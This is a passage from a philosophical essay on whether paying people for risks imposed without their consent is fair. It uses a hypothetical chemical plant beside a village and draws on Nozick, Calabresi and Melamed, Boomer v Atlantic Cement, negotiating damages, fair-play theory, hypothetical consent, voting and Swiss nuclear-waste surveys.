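In version 3 the firm exposes the village without asking and pays it 2 million, the least the villagers would have accepted. The village gets money and the firm gets to run its plant, much as if the firm had bought permission, but nobody agreed to a sale. Versions 3 and 4 are quasi-transactions, which are impositions that come with a payment and that people treat as exchanges. If a quasi-transaction is enough like a real exchange, theories about unfair deals might apply to it after all.

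Robert Nozick examined payments of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wanted to show that a minimal state, limited to protecting people's rights, could arise without violating anyone's rights. Such a state stops people from enforcing their own rights in ways it considers too risky, so Nozick needed to know when paying people makes it permissible to act on them without their permission. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step, though he thinks it is the most impressive modern one. We can assess Nozick's views about payment without deciding whether his attempt succeeds.

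### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with her consent. A surgeon may operate on a willing patient, for example, but not on one who hasn't agreed. Nozick asks whether morality forbids all crossings without consent, or allows them if the person who crosses compensates the victim.

Full compensation is the least payment that leaves a person no worse off than if the other party had not acted. For the village, it is 2 million. Nozick assumes that victims take reasonable precautions. If the villagers can avoid half the danger by going indoors when a siren sounds, the firm owes them for the trouble of doing so and for the danger that remains, but not for the extra danger someone faces by ignoring the siren.

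It can be hard to say how someone would otherwise have fared. Suppose jobs were already leaving the village and house prices were falling. The firm could measure its effect against this year's prices or against the lower prices the villagers could expect next year. Nozick mentions this problem but sets it aside. The plant case avoids it by stating what the villagers would accept.

### Who keeps the surplus

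Nozick objects that a law letting anyone cross a boundary by paying full compensation gives the entire surplus to whoever crosses. If a firm would pay up to 10 million to cross and a village would accept as little as 2 million, any price in between leaves both better off. Normally they would have to bargain over the price. A rule of full compensation sets it at 2 million, so the firm gets the full 8 million surplus.

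In version 3, the firm's payment of 2 million covers the village's loss but leaves the firm with the whole surplus of 8 million. A payment of 6 million would give each side 4 million of it.

Nozick thought there was no acceptable theory of a just price, but also that nobody had given any reason for always favouring one party. These views are compatible, because we can sometimes recognise an unfair division without being able to say what a fair one is. For example, we don't need to know the right price of a house to object to a law that makes every owner sell at the lowest price she would take.

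The firm might reply that it designed and financed the plant, while the villagers are only exposed to the danger. But the 10 million is the firm's gain after its own costs, and people who contribute only permission often share in the gains from a sale. For example, a farmer who lets a railway cross her field can ask for more than the value of the lost grass.

Full compensation is also hard to define when several buyers want the same thing. Suppose a second firm would pay the village 5 million for the site. Villagers who were free to sell would no longer accept 2 million from the first firm. But if either firm may take the site and pay only for the damage, neither has a reason to offer 5 million. Nozick notes that an owner who knows about the demand may come to value her property at its market price, and wonders whether such a system would have any markets. The rule may therefore keep the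 price low partly by preventing competition between buyers.

One way to repair the rule is to require market compensation, the payment that a negotiation held beforehand would have fixed, which is usually more than full compensation. Nozick replies that the best way to discover this price is to hold the negotiation, and that any other method would be very inaccurate and cumbersome. The village in version 1 settles for 2.1 million, but a more patient village, or one with a better lawyer, might have got 6 million or even 9 million.

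Market compensation can also be unfair. If negotiations would have ended at 2.1 million, a firm that pays that amount without asking has paid full market compensation, but the village still gets almost none of the surplus.

### Fear and other reasons to ask first

Nozick also had objections that a generous price would not answer. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour did well. But if a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. You would still be afraid if he offered $500 more than enough to make up for the injury. According to Nozick, this is because people who are afraid focus on the broken arm, and not on whether the injury and the payment together are worth having.

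The attacker could pay his victim for the fear as well. But if the law lets people break arms for a fee, people whom nobody ever attacks will also be afraid. No particular attacker has caused their fear, so it is unclear who should pay them for it. By contrast, Nozick says he wouldn't be anxious if he were warned that someone might take his car for a while and compensate him fully. The argument from fear therefore applies only to impositions that people dread.

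The plant may or may not be one of them. Nozick accepts that a very small risk might frighten nobody, although many small risks together could. If firms could build dangerous plants beside any village as long as they paid, people elsewhere might worry that their village was next, and the 6 million in version 4 would not compensate them.

Nozick adds that crossing and paying can ruin people's plans, that money can't make up for some injuries, and that the person who crosses may be unable to pay. He also says that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means". The philosopher David Sobel complains that Nozick never explains this last charge. One explanation is that, for Nozick, owning something mainly means having the right to decide what happens to it. A stranger who takes your bicycle and leaves more money than it was worth has still made that decision for you. In this sense the firm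 could use the villagers as means even though it would earn just as much beside an empty field.

Even so, Nozick didn't want to forbid every crossing. If the law punished accidents, careful people would live in fear of punishment. Sometimes asking permission is impossible or extremely expensive, for example when nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or when she is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Forbidding all such acts would prevent some that do a great deal of good. But he denied that a marginal gain in efficiency could justify crossing without permission, even if the victim receives more than full compensation.

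Nozick admitted he had no precise principle for deciding which boundary crossings to allow. But the firm in the plant case doesn't have the excuses he considered, because it knows which village it will endanger and can easily ask for consent. Even version 4 is therefore hard to defend by his standards.

### Paying for a risk

The firm may never injure anyone, so it is unclear how small a chance of harm can violate a right. Nozick considered multiplying the harm by its probability and counting the risk as a violation if the result exceeds some threshold. But defenders of natural rights usually think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If so, the threshold could be no higher than the loss of a pin, and many everyday risks would exceed it. Nozick found no principled way to set the threshold.

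He describes three ways the law could treat a risky act. It could forbid the act and punish it even if nobody gets hurt, allow it if the people who get hurt receive compensation, or allow it if everyone exposed to the risk receives compensation. Versions 3 and 4 take the last approach.

If the firm pays only for injuries, it will probably never pay anything, but an accident could leave it owing far more than it has. If it pays for exposure instead, it pays 2 million now.

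People exposed to a risk can sometimes convert payment for exposure into compensation for harm, or the reverse. If an insurer would cover the villagers' losses for 1.5 million, the villagers could buy that cover with part of the 2 million and keep 0.5 million. Someone with a right to compensation after an accident could sell that right to a company beforehand. Nozick thought that paying for exposure might be the next best option where the harm is death, since later payments can't compensate the person who died.

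Nozick also thought it would be fairer to pay people for each risk than to let them exchange permissions to impose risks, as in Charles Fried's common pool. But working out what every driver owes every pedestrian would be very expensive. That expense is a good reason to accept approximate fairness on the roads, but not in the plant case.

Nozick seems to relax his own objection about the surplus when he discusses pollution. He says that society should allow a polluting activity only if its benefits exceed its costs, and that those who benefit should compensate those who suffer. Airlines might soundproof the houses near an airport and then pay for any remaining loss in their value. The neighbours would then be no worse off, but they would get none of the surplus. Nozick could defend this by pointing to the cost of bargaining with thousands of households, but the firm can't use that defence.

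### Property rules and liability rules

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe different ways the law can protect an entitlement, such as a right to breathe clean air. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it by paying a price the state sets, even if the holder would have demanded more.

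Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is that bargaining can prevent changes that would benefit everyone. They imagine a tract of land called Guidacres, with 1,000 owners who each value their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people in a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town, and the land is worth $8 million to its owners. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus, the total price may rise above $10 million, and the town won't get its park. If the town can take the land at a price set by the state, holdouts can't block the park.

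The same thing could happen in the plant case. Suppose 100 villagers each bear a burden of 20,000, each can veto the plant, and each asks for 110,000. The firm would have to pay 11 million for a plant that earns it 10 million, so it won't build, although everyone could have gained. A liability rule avoids this outcome, but it stops villagers from bargaining for a share of the surplus, which is what Nozick objected to.

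Calabresi and Melamed's distinction yields four possible rules for pollution. The table shows how each applies to the plant, assuming that bargaining is easy and safety is worth 2 million to the village under every rule.

| Rule | What happens in the plant case | Payment to the village |
|---|---|---|
| The village may stop the plant | The firm buys permission | Between 2 and 10 |
| The firm may run the plant if it pays damages | The firm pays what a court decides | 2, if the court values the loss correctly |
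| The firm may run the plant without paying | The village could pay the firm to stop, but won't offer the 10 that it would take | 0 |
| The village may stop the plant if it pays for the firm's loss | The village would have to pay 10, so it doesn't | 0 |

*Amounts in millions.*

The firm runs the plant under every rule and only the payment changes, so someone who cares only about the total gain may be indifferent between the rules. For the villagers, the top and bottom rows differ by at least 2 million and in whether the villagers can refuse.

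Nozick rejects the idea that people must pay to be free of unusual dangers. He asks whether residents who stop a nearby manufacturer from using a very risky process must compensate him, and answers, "Surely not." He would make an exception if the process were the manufacturer's only way to earn a living. Calabresi and Melamed defend payment in some cases, such as when a factory that employs many poor workers burns cheap coal near a wealthy district. Making the rich homeowners pay for cleaner coal could reduce the pollution without putting the workers out of a job. This argument doesn't justify making a poor village pay a profitable firm to pollute less.

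Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law shouldn't turn all property rules into liability rules. If a thief had to pay only the value of what he took, people could take anything at a price set by the state, which might be less than it was worth to the owner. So the law adds a further penalty to deter people from taking things instead of buying them. Careless drivers are different because they can't bargain in advance with everyone they might hit, whereas a thief knows what he wants and who owns it. The firm resembles the thief in this respect, although holdouts among the villagers could still make bargaining difficult.

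In *Who Owns What?*, Markovits and Schwartz criticise the idea that the law should choose whichever remedy costs least to implement, and argue that the remedy follows from the entitlement. A buyer with a right to particular goods needs a court to order their delivery, while a buyer with a right to the value of the goods needs only money. Similarly, 2 million is enough if the villagers have a right not to be worse off, but no payment from the firm can satisfy a right to decide whether to live beside a dangerous plant.

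### The cement plant near Albany

*Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, is a well-known legal example of a quasi-transaction. A cement plant near Albany was damaging its neighbours' property with dirt, smoke and vibration. The established rule in New York was that a court would order a company to stop causing substantial damage, however much stopping would cost. An earlier court had applied this rule to a pulp mill that was polluting a stream beside a farm, although the mill had cost more than a million dollars and the farmer's loss was small.

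The trial court put the permanent damage to the seven plaintiffs at $185,000 in total, an average of about $26,000 each. Atlantic Cement had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The New York Court of Appeals abandoned the old rule by four votes to one. It sent the case back for an injunction that would end once the company had paid permanent damages, and left the trial court free to reconsider the amount. After payment, neither the plaintiffs nor later owners of their land could claim further damages for the pollution.

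The majority considered giving the company 18 months to solve the problem but thought that no single firm could develop better dust control so quickly. It also noted that the threat of closure would put the company under pressure to settle. That pressure would have allowed the neighbours to bargain for part of the surplus. With a firm order to close the plant, they could have asked for far more than $185,000, because the company stood to lose so much. The court's solution covered their losses and left the surplus with the company.

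Judge Jasen dissented, accusing the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" by letting the company harm its neighbours for a fee. Courts elsewhere had allowed similar arrangements, but for activities that mainly served the public. Atlantic Cement was polluting for private gain, and had known about its neighbours and the likely effects when it opened the plant in 1962. Jasen would have closed the plant unless it ended the nuisance within 18 months.

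He also thought that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. The majority expected the risk of such damages to encourage research. Both could be right, because the prospect of damages gives companies a reason to plan cleaner plants, but once a company has paid for all future harm in a single payment, the damages give it no reason to improve. Annual damages that decreased as the company reduced the dust would have kept giving it a reason to do so.

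*Boomer* concerned past and continuing damage to property, not a chance of death. Jasen pointed out that this kind of dust also endangers health, but the $185,000 covered only the plaintiffs' property. The majority said that public health agencies could still take action. If a court priced the danger in the plant case from house prices alone, it could call the payment complete and still leave out what the villagers feared most.

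### The price of a bargain that never happened

English courts sometimes award something closer to market compensation by asking what the parties would have agreed if they had negotiated. The UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018) calls such awards "negotiating damages" and traces their history. In an example from an early judgment, someone takes out a horse that its owner keeps for hire, without permission, and brings it back unharmed. The borrower owes the owner a reasonable fee, even if he argues that the owner has lost nothing, because the owner has lost the chance to charge for the ride.

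In the *Wrotham Park* case of 1974, developers built houses without seeking the approval they needed from a neighbouring estate. The judge refused to order the houses demolished. The estate had lost no value, so ordinary damages would have been close to zero. Instead, the judge awarded what the estate's owners might reasonably have asked for their permission, even though they would have refused to bargain. Landowners in their position commonly asked for a third or a half of the development value, but the judge set the sum at 5% of the expected profits, partly because the owners hadn't objected when the land went on sale for housing.

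Under the 2018 judgment, these awards are meant to compensate for a loss, not to confiscate a gain. The defendant's profit matters only as evidence of what he would have paid. Even if the plant never has an accident, the villagers in version 2 could use this reasoning to argue that the firm took something it should have paid for, namely permission to expose them.

The argument has limits, though. Morris-Garner had sold her share of a care business and promised not to compete with it for three years, but set up a rival. An expert for her former company put its losses at between £3.4 million and £4.6 million. Another put the price of releasing her from the promise at between £5.6 million and £6.3 million. The lower courts let the company claim this hypothetical price. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and, as the barrister O'Grady reports, sent the case back for the judge to measure the actual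 financial loss. According to the law firm Stewarts, negotiating damages are now available for a breach of contract only if the breach caused the loss of "a valuable asset created or protected by the right".

A right to be free of danger isn't obviously an asset of that kind. People own land partly so that they can sell or rent it, but few villagers think of their safety as something to license. The UK Supreme Court also accepted that imaginary negotiations are artificial, can look more precise than they are, and don't work at all if any reasonable person would have refused permission. A court could perhaps imagine the villagers accepting a tiny risk for a fee, but could hardly imagine them agreeing to let the firm poison one of their children.

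### Exchanges that only the state may force

In *One Step Beyond Nozick's Minimal State* (2005), the legal scholar Richard Epstein defends some exchanges without consent. He argues that Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, overlooked how important these exchanges are for public goods such as roads and sewers, which neither private markets nor a minimal state can supply. A single landowner could block a road or demand an enormous price for her field. Epstein would let the state take the field if it gives her enough, in money or other benefits, to make her better off by her own standards. This is stricter than Nozick's full compensation, which requires only that she be no worse off.

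Hummel (1987), reviewing Epstein's book *Takings*, explains that Epstein gives this power to the state and not to private individuals. The state must pay the full value of what it takes and divide the benefits among all members of society in proportion to their existing wealth. This answers Nozick's question about the surplus, although the answer favours the rich. Suppose that only the firm's owners and the villagers are involved, and that the villagers have a tenth of the wealth. They would receive 2 million for their loss and a tenth of the 8 million surplus, or 2.8 million altogether. If they were as rich as the owners, they would receive 6 million.

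Epstein wants to keep the state from using forced exchanges to redistribute wealth, and dividing the benefits according to wealth does this. But if the firm chose this village because poor people are easy to ignore, the villagers' poverty would also reduce their share of the benefits.

Epstein's theory doesn't allow the firm to force an exchange on its own. The government might use the theory to justify a power station that the whole region needs, if every suitable site were occupied and a few residents were holding out. Jasen drew a similar line between public and private purposes in *Boomer*. A private firm can also create public benefits, such as jobs and cheaper goods, but it isn't accountable to the villagers, and it profits from its own estimate of what it owes them.

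### A fair price without the power to refuse

The village gets a little of the surplus in version 1 and none in version 3. So if 2.1 million is too low a price for permission, 2 million is too low a price for going ahead without it. Version 1 may even be easier to defend if, as Ferguson argues, valid consent can excuse an unfair price, because only the firm in version 1 has consent.

Exploitation theory can therefore be useful even though quasi-transactions are not real exchanges. Theories of compensation mainly address whether the payment covers the loss, while exploitation theory also addresses how the parties should divide what is left after the loss is covered. Its standards for that division can apply to a payment that nobody negotiated, although they still differ widely from one another.

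| How to set the price | Payment | Village's part of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 2 | 0 |
| The bargain in version 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| The loss plus 5% of the surplus, adapted from *Wrotham Park* | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Epstein's division, if the village has a tenth of the wealth | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| The loss plus a third of the surplus | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Nash's bargaining solution | 6 | 4 |

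*Amounts in millions.*

Someone who can't choose between 2.8 million and 6 million can still conclude that 2 million is too little. Any payment up to 2 million does some good even without consent, because it makes the firm account for more of the danger. A firm that expected to gain only 1.5 million from its plant would not build it if it had to pay the village 2 million.

But even the highest payment in the table doesn't give the villagers the chance to say no, which a buyer's offer would. The stated price of 2 million is also a total for the whole village, and a couple with a newborn baby might refuse any sum. Under a liability rule a court will price their safety anyway, perhaps at what their neighbours would accept, and they will have to live with the danger or move.

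The power to refuse also affects terms other than the price. Villagers who could say no might agree only if the firm used thicker tanks, closed the plant at night and let an independent engineer inspect it. They might prefer those terms to an extra 4 million. A firm that sets the payment alone may never learn this. Nozick's point about prices applies to these terms too, because the best way to find out which ones people want is to negotiate with them.

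A real sale also gives the buyer permission. In version 1 the villagers agreed to the plant, so if their consent was valid, they can't fairly complain that it is there. In version 4 they have agreed to nothing, so they can still object to the plant and campaign to close it. Keeping the money might count as accepting the firm's terms. If it doesn't, the firm has paid a fair price for permission it didn't get.

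A quasi-transaction is therefore like a deal only in that the payment divides the gains in a way we can judge fair or unfair. Unlike a valid agreement, the payment doesn't give the firm the right to create the risk.

### Paying a little and paying nothing

Applying standards of fair price to quasi-transactions seems to have an odd result. Suppose the firm builds without asking and pays 1 million. The village is 1 million worse off than with no plant, but 1 million better off than in version 2. If exploitation requires an exchange, and paying the village comes close enough to one, then this firm exploits the village, while the firm in version 2, which pays nothing, does not. A firm that wanted to avoid the charge of exploitation would therefore do better to pay nothing. Steiner's theory has a similar result when a firm that is already running its plant buys a cheap settlement.

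One response is to deny that a small payment creates an exchange. A mugger who takes $100 and hands back $5 for the bus has robbed his victim of $95, not bought it at an unfair price. Similarly, we could say that a firm that pays 1 million has imposed a smaller loss. This removes the oddity, but anyone who gives this response can't also criticise the 2 million in version 3 as an unfair deal.

Another response is that paying nothing is the most unfair division of all. If 6 million is the fair payment, the village is 6 million short when it gets nothing and 5 million short when it gets 1 million. Its complaint weakens steadily as the payment grows, with no sudden change when the firm goes from paying nothing to paying something. This fits the wider accounts, on which people can be exploited without any exchange. Even someone who reserves the word "exploitation" for exchanges can accept the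 comparison and hold that, if the firm in version 2 isn't guilty of exploitation, this is only because it has done something worse.

Paying a little can be worse than paying nothing if the payment takes something else away. In *Boomer*, the plaintiffs lost the right to claim further damages once the company had paid. Suppose the villagers in version 2 can sue the firm, and their chance of winning is worth 1.5 million to them. If the firm pays them 1 million and the payment legally counts as a final settlement, they are 0.5 million worse off than if it had paid nothing. The firm has then taken their legal claim as well as their safety and paid too little for both, so it is not paradoxical to criticise it more harshly than if it had paid nothing.

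The paradox of exploitation, which arises for deals like version 1, is harder to escape. In those deals, the firm can say that it was free to make no offer and that the village wanted the one it made. A firm that builds without asking and pays 1 million can't use that defence. Paying is an improvement on version 2, but if exposing people for nothing is wrong, the improvement shows only that the firm has done less wrong than it might have. It could also have asked the village, or not built at all.

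Version 4 brings some of the puzzle back. The firm could have built nothing, which would have left the villagers' prospects 4 million worse. If only their prospects matter, it is hard to see what they have to complain about. But the argument for version 1 was that the village wanted the deal, and in version 4 nobody has found out whether it did.

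## Can acceptance, hypothetical agreement or a vote replace consent?

In version 1 the village accepts the firm's offer, but a village can't agree to something the way a person can. If 99 of its 100 residents sign and one refuses, it is unclear whether the village has agreed. Anyone who thinks the firm in version 4 should have asked first also has to say whose refusal should have stopped it. If the firm doesn't need every signature, something has to replace the missing ones. That might be people's acceptance of the money, a claim about what they would have agreed to, or the result of a vote.

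### If everyone has a veto

The idea of informed consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the Nuremberg Code was a response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments and called the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". A patient who refuses an operation usually stops only her own, but a villager who refuses to live beside a plant stops it for everyone, including neighbours who want the money and customers who want its products.

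The more people have a veto, the more likely it is that someone will use it. If each villager has a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 will agree is only about 37%. With 1,000 villagers, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Some people will refuse only because they want more money. Suppose each villager bears a burden of 20,000, and 99 of them have signed for that amount. The firm has promised 1.98 million and could still pay up to 8.02 million for the last signature, about 400 times what each of the others accepted. If the villagers foresee this, nobody will want to sign early. Calabresi and Melamed worried about landowners blocking a park for the same reason. But the couple with the newborn baby, who would refuse any sum, look just like a neighbour who is waiting for a better offer. A rule that stops the neighbour from holding out therefore overrides the couple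 too.

Hansson defends a right against risk, but he argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong model for projects that affect whole groups. One reason is that nobody can say exactly who is in the group. The plant's neighbours might include a farm five kilometres away, or people who will move to the village next year. He also thought it unrealistic to give every affected person a veto. His main objection was that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be helping to develop the alternatives. The villagers might have suggested another site, for example, but a consent form gives them no way to do that.

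These problems are worse for geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate system to counter climate change. Wong points out in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that getting explicit consent from everyone affected seems practically impossible, and that people who don't exist yet can't give it at all. Even those who could answer might not give valid consent, because scientists can't tell them what will happen and some schemes leave no way to opt out.

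Wong also distinguishes two reasons for wanting consent. It can make a public decision legitimate, and it can justify a risk to the particular person who bears it. A substitute might do only one of these. For example, a fair election might give the government the authority to license the plant, but a villager who lives by the fence could still ask why she should be the one in danger.

Häggström draws on Hansson and Wong to describe a dilemma. If everyone had a veto, the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. But any weaker rule, in a phrase he quotes from Hansson, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit large engineering projects, but says that AI companies still need collective consent through democratic politics.

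The dilemma is less severe if the veto covers only serious risks. One village's refusal to host a chemical plant would not stop technological progress, since the firm could try elsewhere. This limit helps much less when a project endangers millions of people.

### Taking the benefits

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that when some people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint in return, even if they never agreed to it. The political philosopher John Rawls developed this idea into a principle of fairness for just schemes that benefit everyone involved but that some people could enjoy without contributing. Under this principle, a person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do her part. The firm might use it to argue that villagers who have taken its money must put up with the danger.

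Nozick thought the principle made it too easy to impose debts on others. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it. Your turn comes after 138 days. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, but you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take your turn, just as someone who throws books into people's houses can't then demand payment for them.

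Simmons (1979) replies in *The Principle of Fair Play* that the people in Nozick's examples have only received benefits, not accepted them. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood that votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to contribute, but then takes water home from the well every night. Simmons thinks Jones now owes his share of the cost, even though he never consented to the scheme. If so, accepting benefits can create a duty without consent.

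Simmons calls benefits like the well water "readily available", meaning that people can easily avoid them. He calls others "open", meaning that people can avoid them only by changing how they live. Nozick's broadcasts are open, because people can escape them only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Someone can accept an open benefit only by taking it willingly, knowing that other people's cooperation provides it, and thinking it worth the burden that comes with it.

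In version 4, the villagers accept the 6 million if they have to apply for it and do, but only receive it if the firm pays it straight into their bank accounts. Even accepting the money is not the same as accepting the danger. Jones could avoid both the water and the bill by staying away from the well, but a villager who sends her money back still lives beside the plant. Keeping it therefore shows only that she prefers danger with money to danger without it.

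The firm also lacks the kind of claim that Jones's neighbours have, since they have already paid for the well and he is leaving the cost to them. If the firm's owners live far from the plant, the villagers are not leaving them to bear the danger alone. The argument would be stronger if the plant purified drinking water for the whole region and every town took a turn at hosting something dangerous. Even then, a villager would owe only a fair share of the burden. Simmons suggests that people who get a small part of a scheme's benefits should bear only a small part of its burdens.

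### Buying the product

Buying something from the firm is more clearly voluntary than receiving a payment. Suppose the plant makes fertiliser, and a villager pays 20 for a bag that is worth 30 to her. She gains 10, but the plant would run and endanger her whether or not she bought the bag. Her purchase shows that the fertiliser is worth its price to her, but not that she would accept a burden of 20,000 to be able to buy it.

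Simmons has a similar character called Willie, who enjoys his tidy neighbourhood but would rather it were ugly than spend his weekends looking after it. In Simmons's view, Willie hasn't accepted the scheme's benefits, because he thinks they aren't worth the work. Unlike Willie, the villager goes to a shop and chooses the fertiliser, so she does accept that benefit. But nobody offered her a choice between having the plant and not having it. A purchase is much better evidence of consent to a risk when refusing to buy would also avoid the risk, as with a ticket for a dangerous fairground ride.

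According to Wong, some writers on risk infer consent from the risks that people accept elsewhere, including in markets. If the villagers drive cars, and the plant is no more dangerous than driving, the firm could say that they already accept risks of this size. Wong objects that this inference assumes people apply the same values in different parts of their lives and keep them over time. It also needs an objective way to compare risks, and it lets the experts who make the comparison decide for everyone else. A simpler objection in the plant case is that people who drive choose to do so and benefit from it.

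If customers share responsibility for the danger, that is a reason to think they owe the villagers something. It doesn't show that the villagers have agreed to the danger, because a customer in a distant city can't consent for someone who lives beside the fence.

### What people would have agreed to

The firm might say instead that the villagers would have agreed if it had asked them. This is plausible in version 4, where the payment improves their prospects by 4 million. Rawls used hypothetical agreement on a larger scale. He argued that the principles of justice are the ones people would choose in what he called the original position, where they don't know their own talents, tastes and ambitions.

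The legal philosopher Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, objects that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, so he would sell it for $100 if someone offered. On Tuesday he learns its value. It would clearly be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Likewise, if the villagers would have accepted 2.1 million last year but have since learned that the tanks leak, the firm can't hold them to that price.

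Dworkin thinks hypothetical agreement is sometimes relevant. In another example, two people playing poker discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. It is reasonable to tell him that he would have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game. But this is only a way of pointing out that the rule is fair and sensible. If he would have agreed only because he was desperate to play and the other person insisted, that hypothetical agreement would be irrelevant to what he should do now.

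Why the villagers would have agreed therefore matters. They would have taken 2.1 million only because no better offer existed, which is also why market compensation can be unfair. Their agreement to 6 million would be more informative if they could have refused but would have accepted because the division seemed reasonable. But it would only show that 6 million is a reasonable price, and we could have argued for that directly.

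A hypothetical choice can still help us see what is unfair about the terms in version 2. Suppose you had to choose a rule for dividing the plant's gains without knowing whether you were its only owner or one of the 100 villagers. With an equal chance of being each person, you would be 100 times as likely to be a villager as the owner. You would probably reject a rule that let the owner keep everything and left the villagers with the danger. But this doesn't show that any actual villager has given up her right to refuse.

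The firm in version 4 could find more support in Dworkin's example of a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one. Dworkin writes that the patient "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have said yes at the time. The managers could say the same of villagers who would have welcomed 6 million.

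But unlike the patient, the villagers can answer. If the firm could easily ask them and doesn't, it is relying on its own guess about what they want, and it profits from guessing that they would agree. The villagers also lose the chance to ask for different terms. And the argument applies only to those who would have said yes, which excludes the couple with the baby. We could describe an idealised villager who accepts any fair price, but that villager's agreement wouldn't be the couple's. Wong raises a similar difficulty for geoengineering, where people with different ideas of a good life may not even accept the same conditions for a hypothetical agreement.

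### Putting it to a vote

Unlike hypothetical agreement, a vote actually takes place, and it prevents a single resident from holding out. Suppose the firm offers 6 million and promises to build nothing if it loses the vote, and 60 of the 100 villagers vote in favour. This improves on version 4 because the villagers could have stopped the plant. But 40 voted against it. If valid consent is what excuses unfair terms, as Ferguson argues, a low price would still wrong those 40.

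The best argument for binding residents who lose the vote is that the village has to make one decision about the plant, and either outcome will disappoint somebody. Counting everyone equally seems fairer than leaving the choice to the firm or to whichever resident refuses. Simmons is less willing to bind people who lose a vote, at least on grounds of fair play. In his example, Jones owes something only once he starts taking water from the well. The majority's decision to dig it doesn't obligate him, and neither does belonging to the neighbourhood. Someone could still defend majority rule as a way of treating people as equals, which doesn't depend on what they have accepted.

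That defence works best when the risks fall on everyone about equally. Suppose again that the ten villagers by the fence each bear a burden worth 100,000 and the other 90 bear about 11,000 each. The firm offers the village 1.2 million, or 12,000 for each villager. The 90 are then each about 900 better off than they would be without the plant, and the ten are each 88,000 worse off. If people vote for their own interests, the offer passes 90 to ten. The village as a whole loses 800,000, because the firm has paid 1.2 million for a burden worth 2 million.

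A majority can therefore accept money for a risk that falls on a minority, even if the minority gets less than full compensation. One remedy is to compensate each person for their own burden first. Another is to have the people by the fence vote separately, so that the deal needs a majority in each group. This protects them better than money alone, but it brings back a smaller version of the holdout problem, because six of the ten could together demand a very high price.

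The result also depends on who can vote. If a region of a million people votes on the plant, the villagers will have almost no influence. If only the village votes, it could block a plant that makes medicine for thousands of patients elsewhere. A town downstream in another country might share the danger but have no vote in either case. Writers on geoengineering often appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. That would include the town, but also every customer. If they all had equal votes, people who wanted slightly cheaper fertiliser could outvote the people the plant might kill. Children and future residents would have no vote.

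Wong discusses a proposal that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. This would protect minorities and outsiders, but then a vote alone couldn't settle whether the firm may build. We would first have to know whether the villagers have a right against the risk, and how strong it is.

An ordinary election gives even weaker authority than a vote on the plant itself. People who chose a government for its tax policy have not approved a dangerous plant by doing so. Häggström therefore asks for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters know enough to judge it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition had been met. Someone who believes in representative government might instead let elected officials decide, as long as voters can remove them. Wong points out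 that the kind of consent people ask for depends partly on the kind of democracy they want.

### Offering money to host nuclear waste

An offer of money can also change how people vote. In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone who lived there. The offer reduced support, although it should have made the repository more attractive. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study, support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second survey of 206. The size of the payment made no difference.

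Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that the money crowded out a sense of civic duty. Someone may be willing to host the waste as a contribution to her country, since it has to go somewhere. Once the government offers to pay, the request looks like a business proposal, and she may decide it is a bad one. She may also feel the government is trying to bribe her.

Other explanations are possible. Residents might have refused in the hope of a better offer, but then larger sums should have won some of them over, unless even the largest was below their price. They might also have taken the money as a sign of danger, since governments don't usually pay people to live beside something harmless. That the amount made no difference doesn't rule this out, because a larger payment is more attractive but could also suggest a larger danger, and the two effects might cancel out. The order of the questions may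 have mattered as well. People could say yes to the first question and appear public-spirited without giving anything up, whereas the second invited them to think about what they would lose.

Swiss people don't seem to object to such payments in general. In a later national poll, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agreed that the region hosting a repository should get a reward, as long as it was not excessive. This doesn't contradict the earlier surveys, because most people in a national poll don't expect to live near the site, and agreeing that a region deserves a reward is different from letting money change one's own answer. In the same poll, 53% thought lower property values were likely. Residents may see a payment for such a loss as fair compensation, even if they would see the same sum as a bribe if it were offered for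 their agreement.

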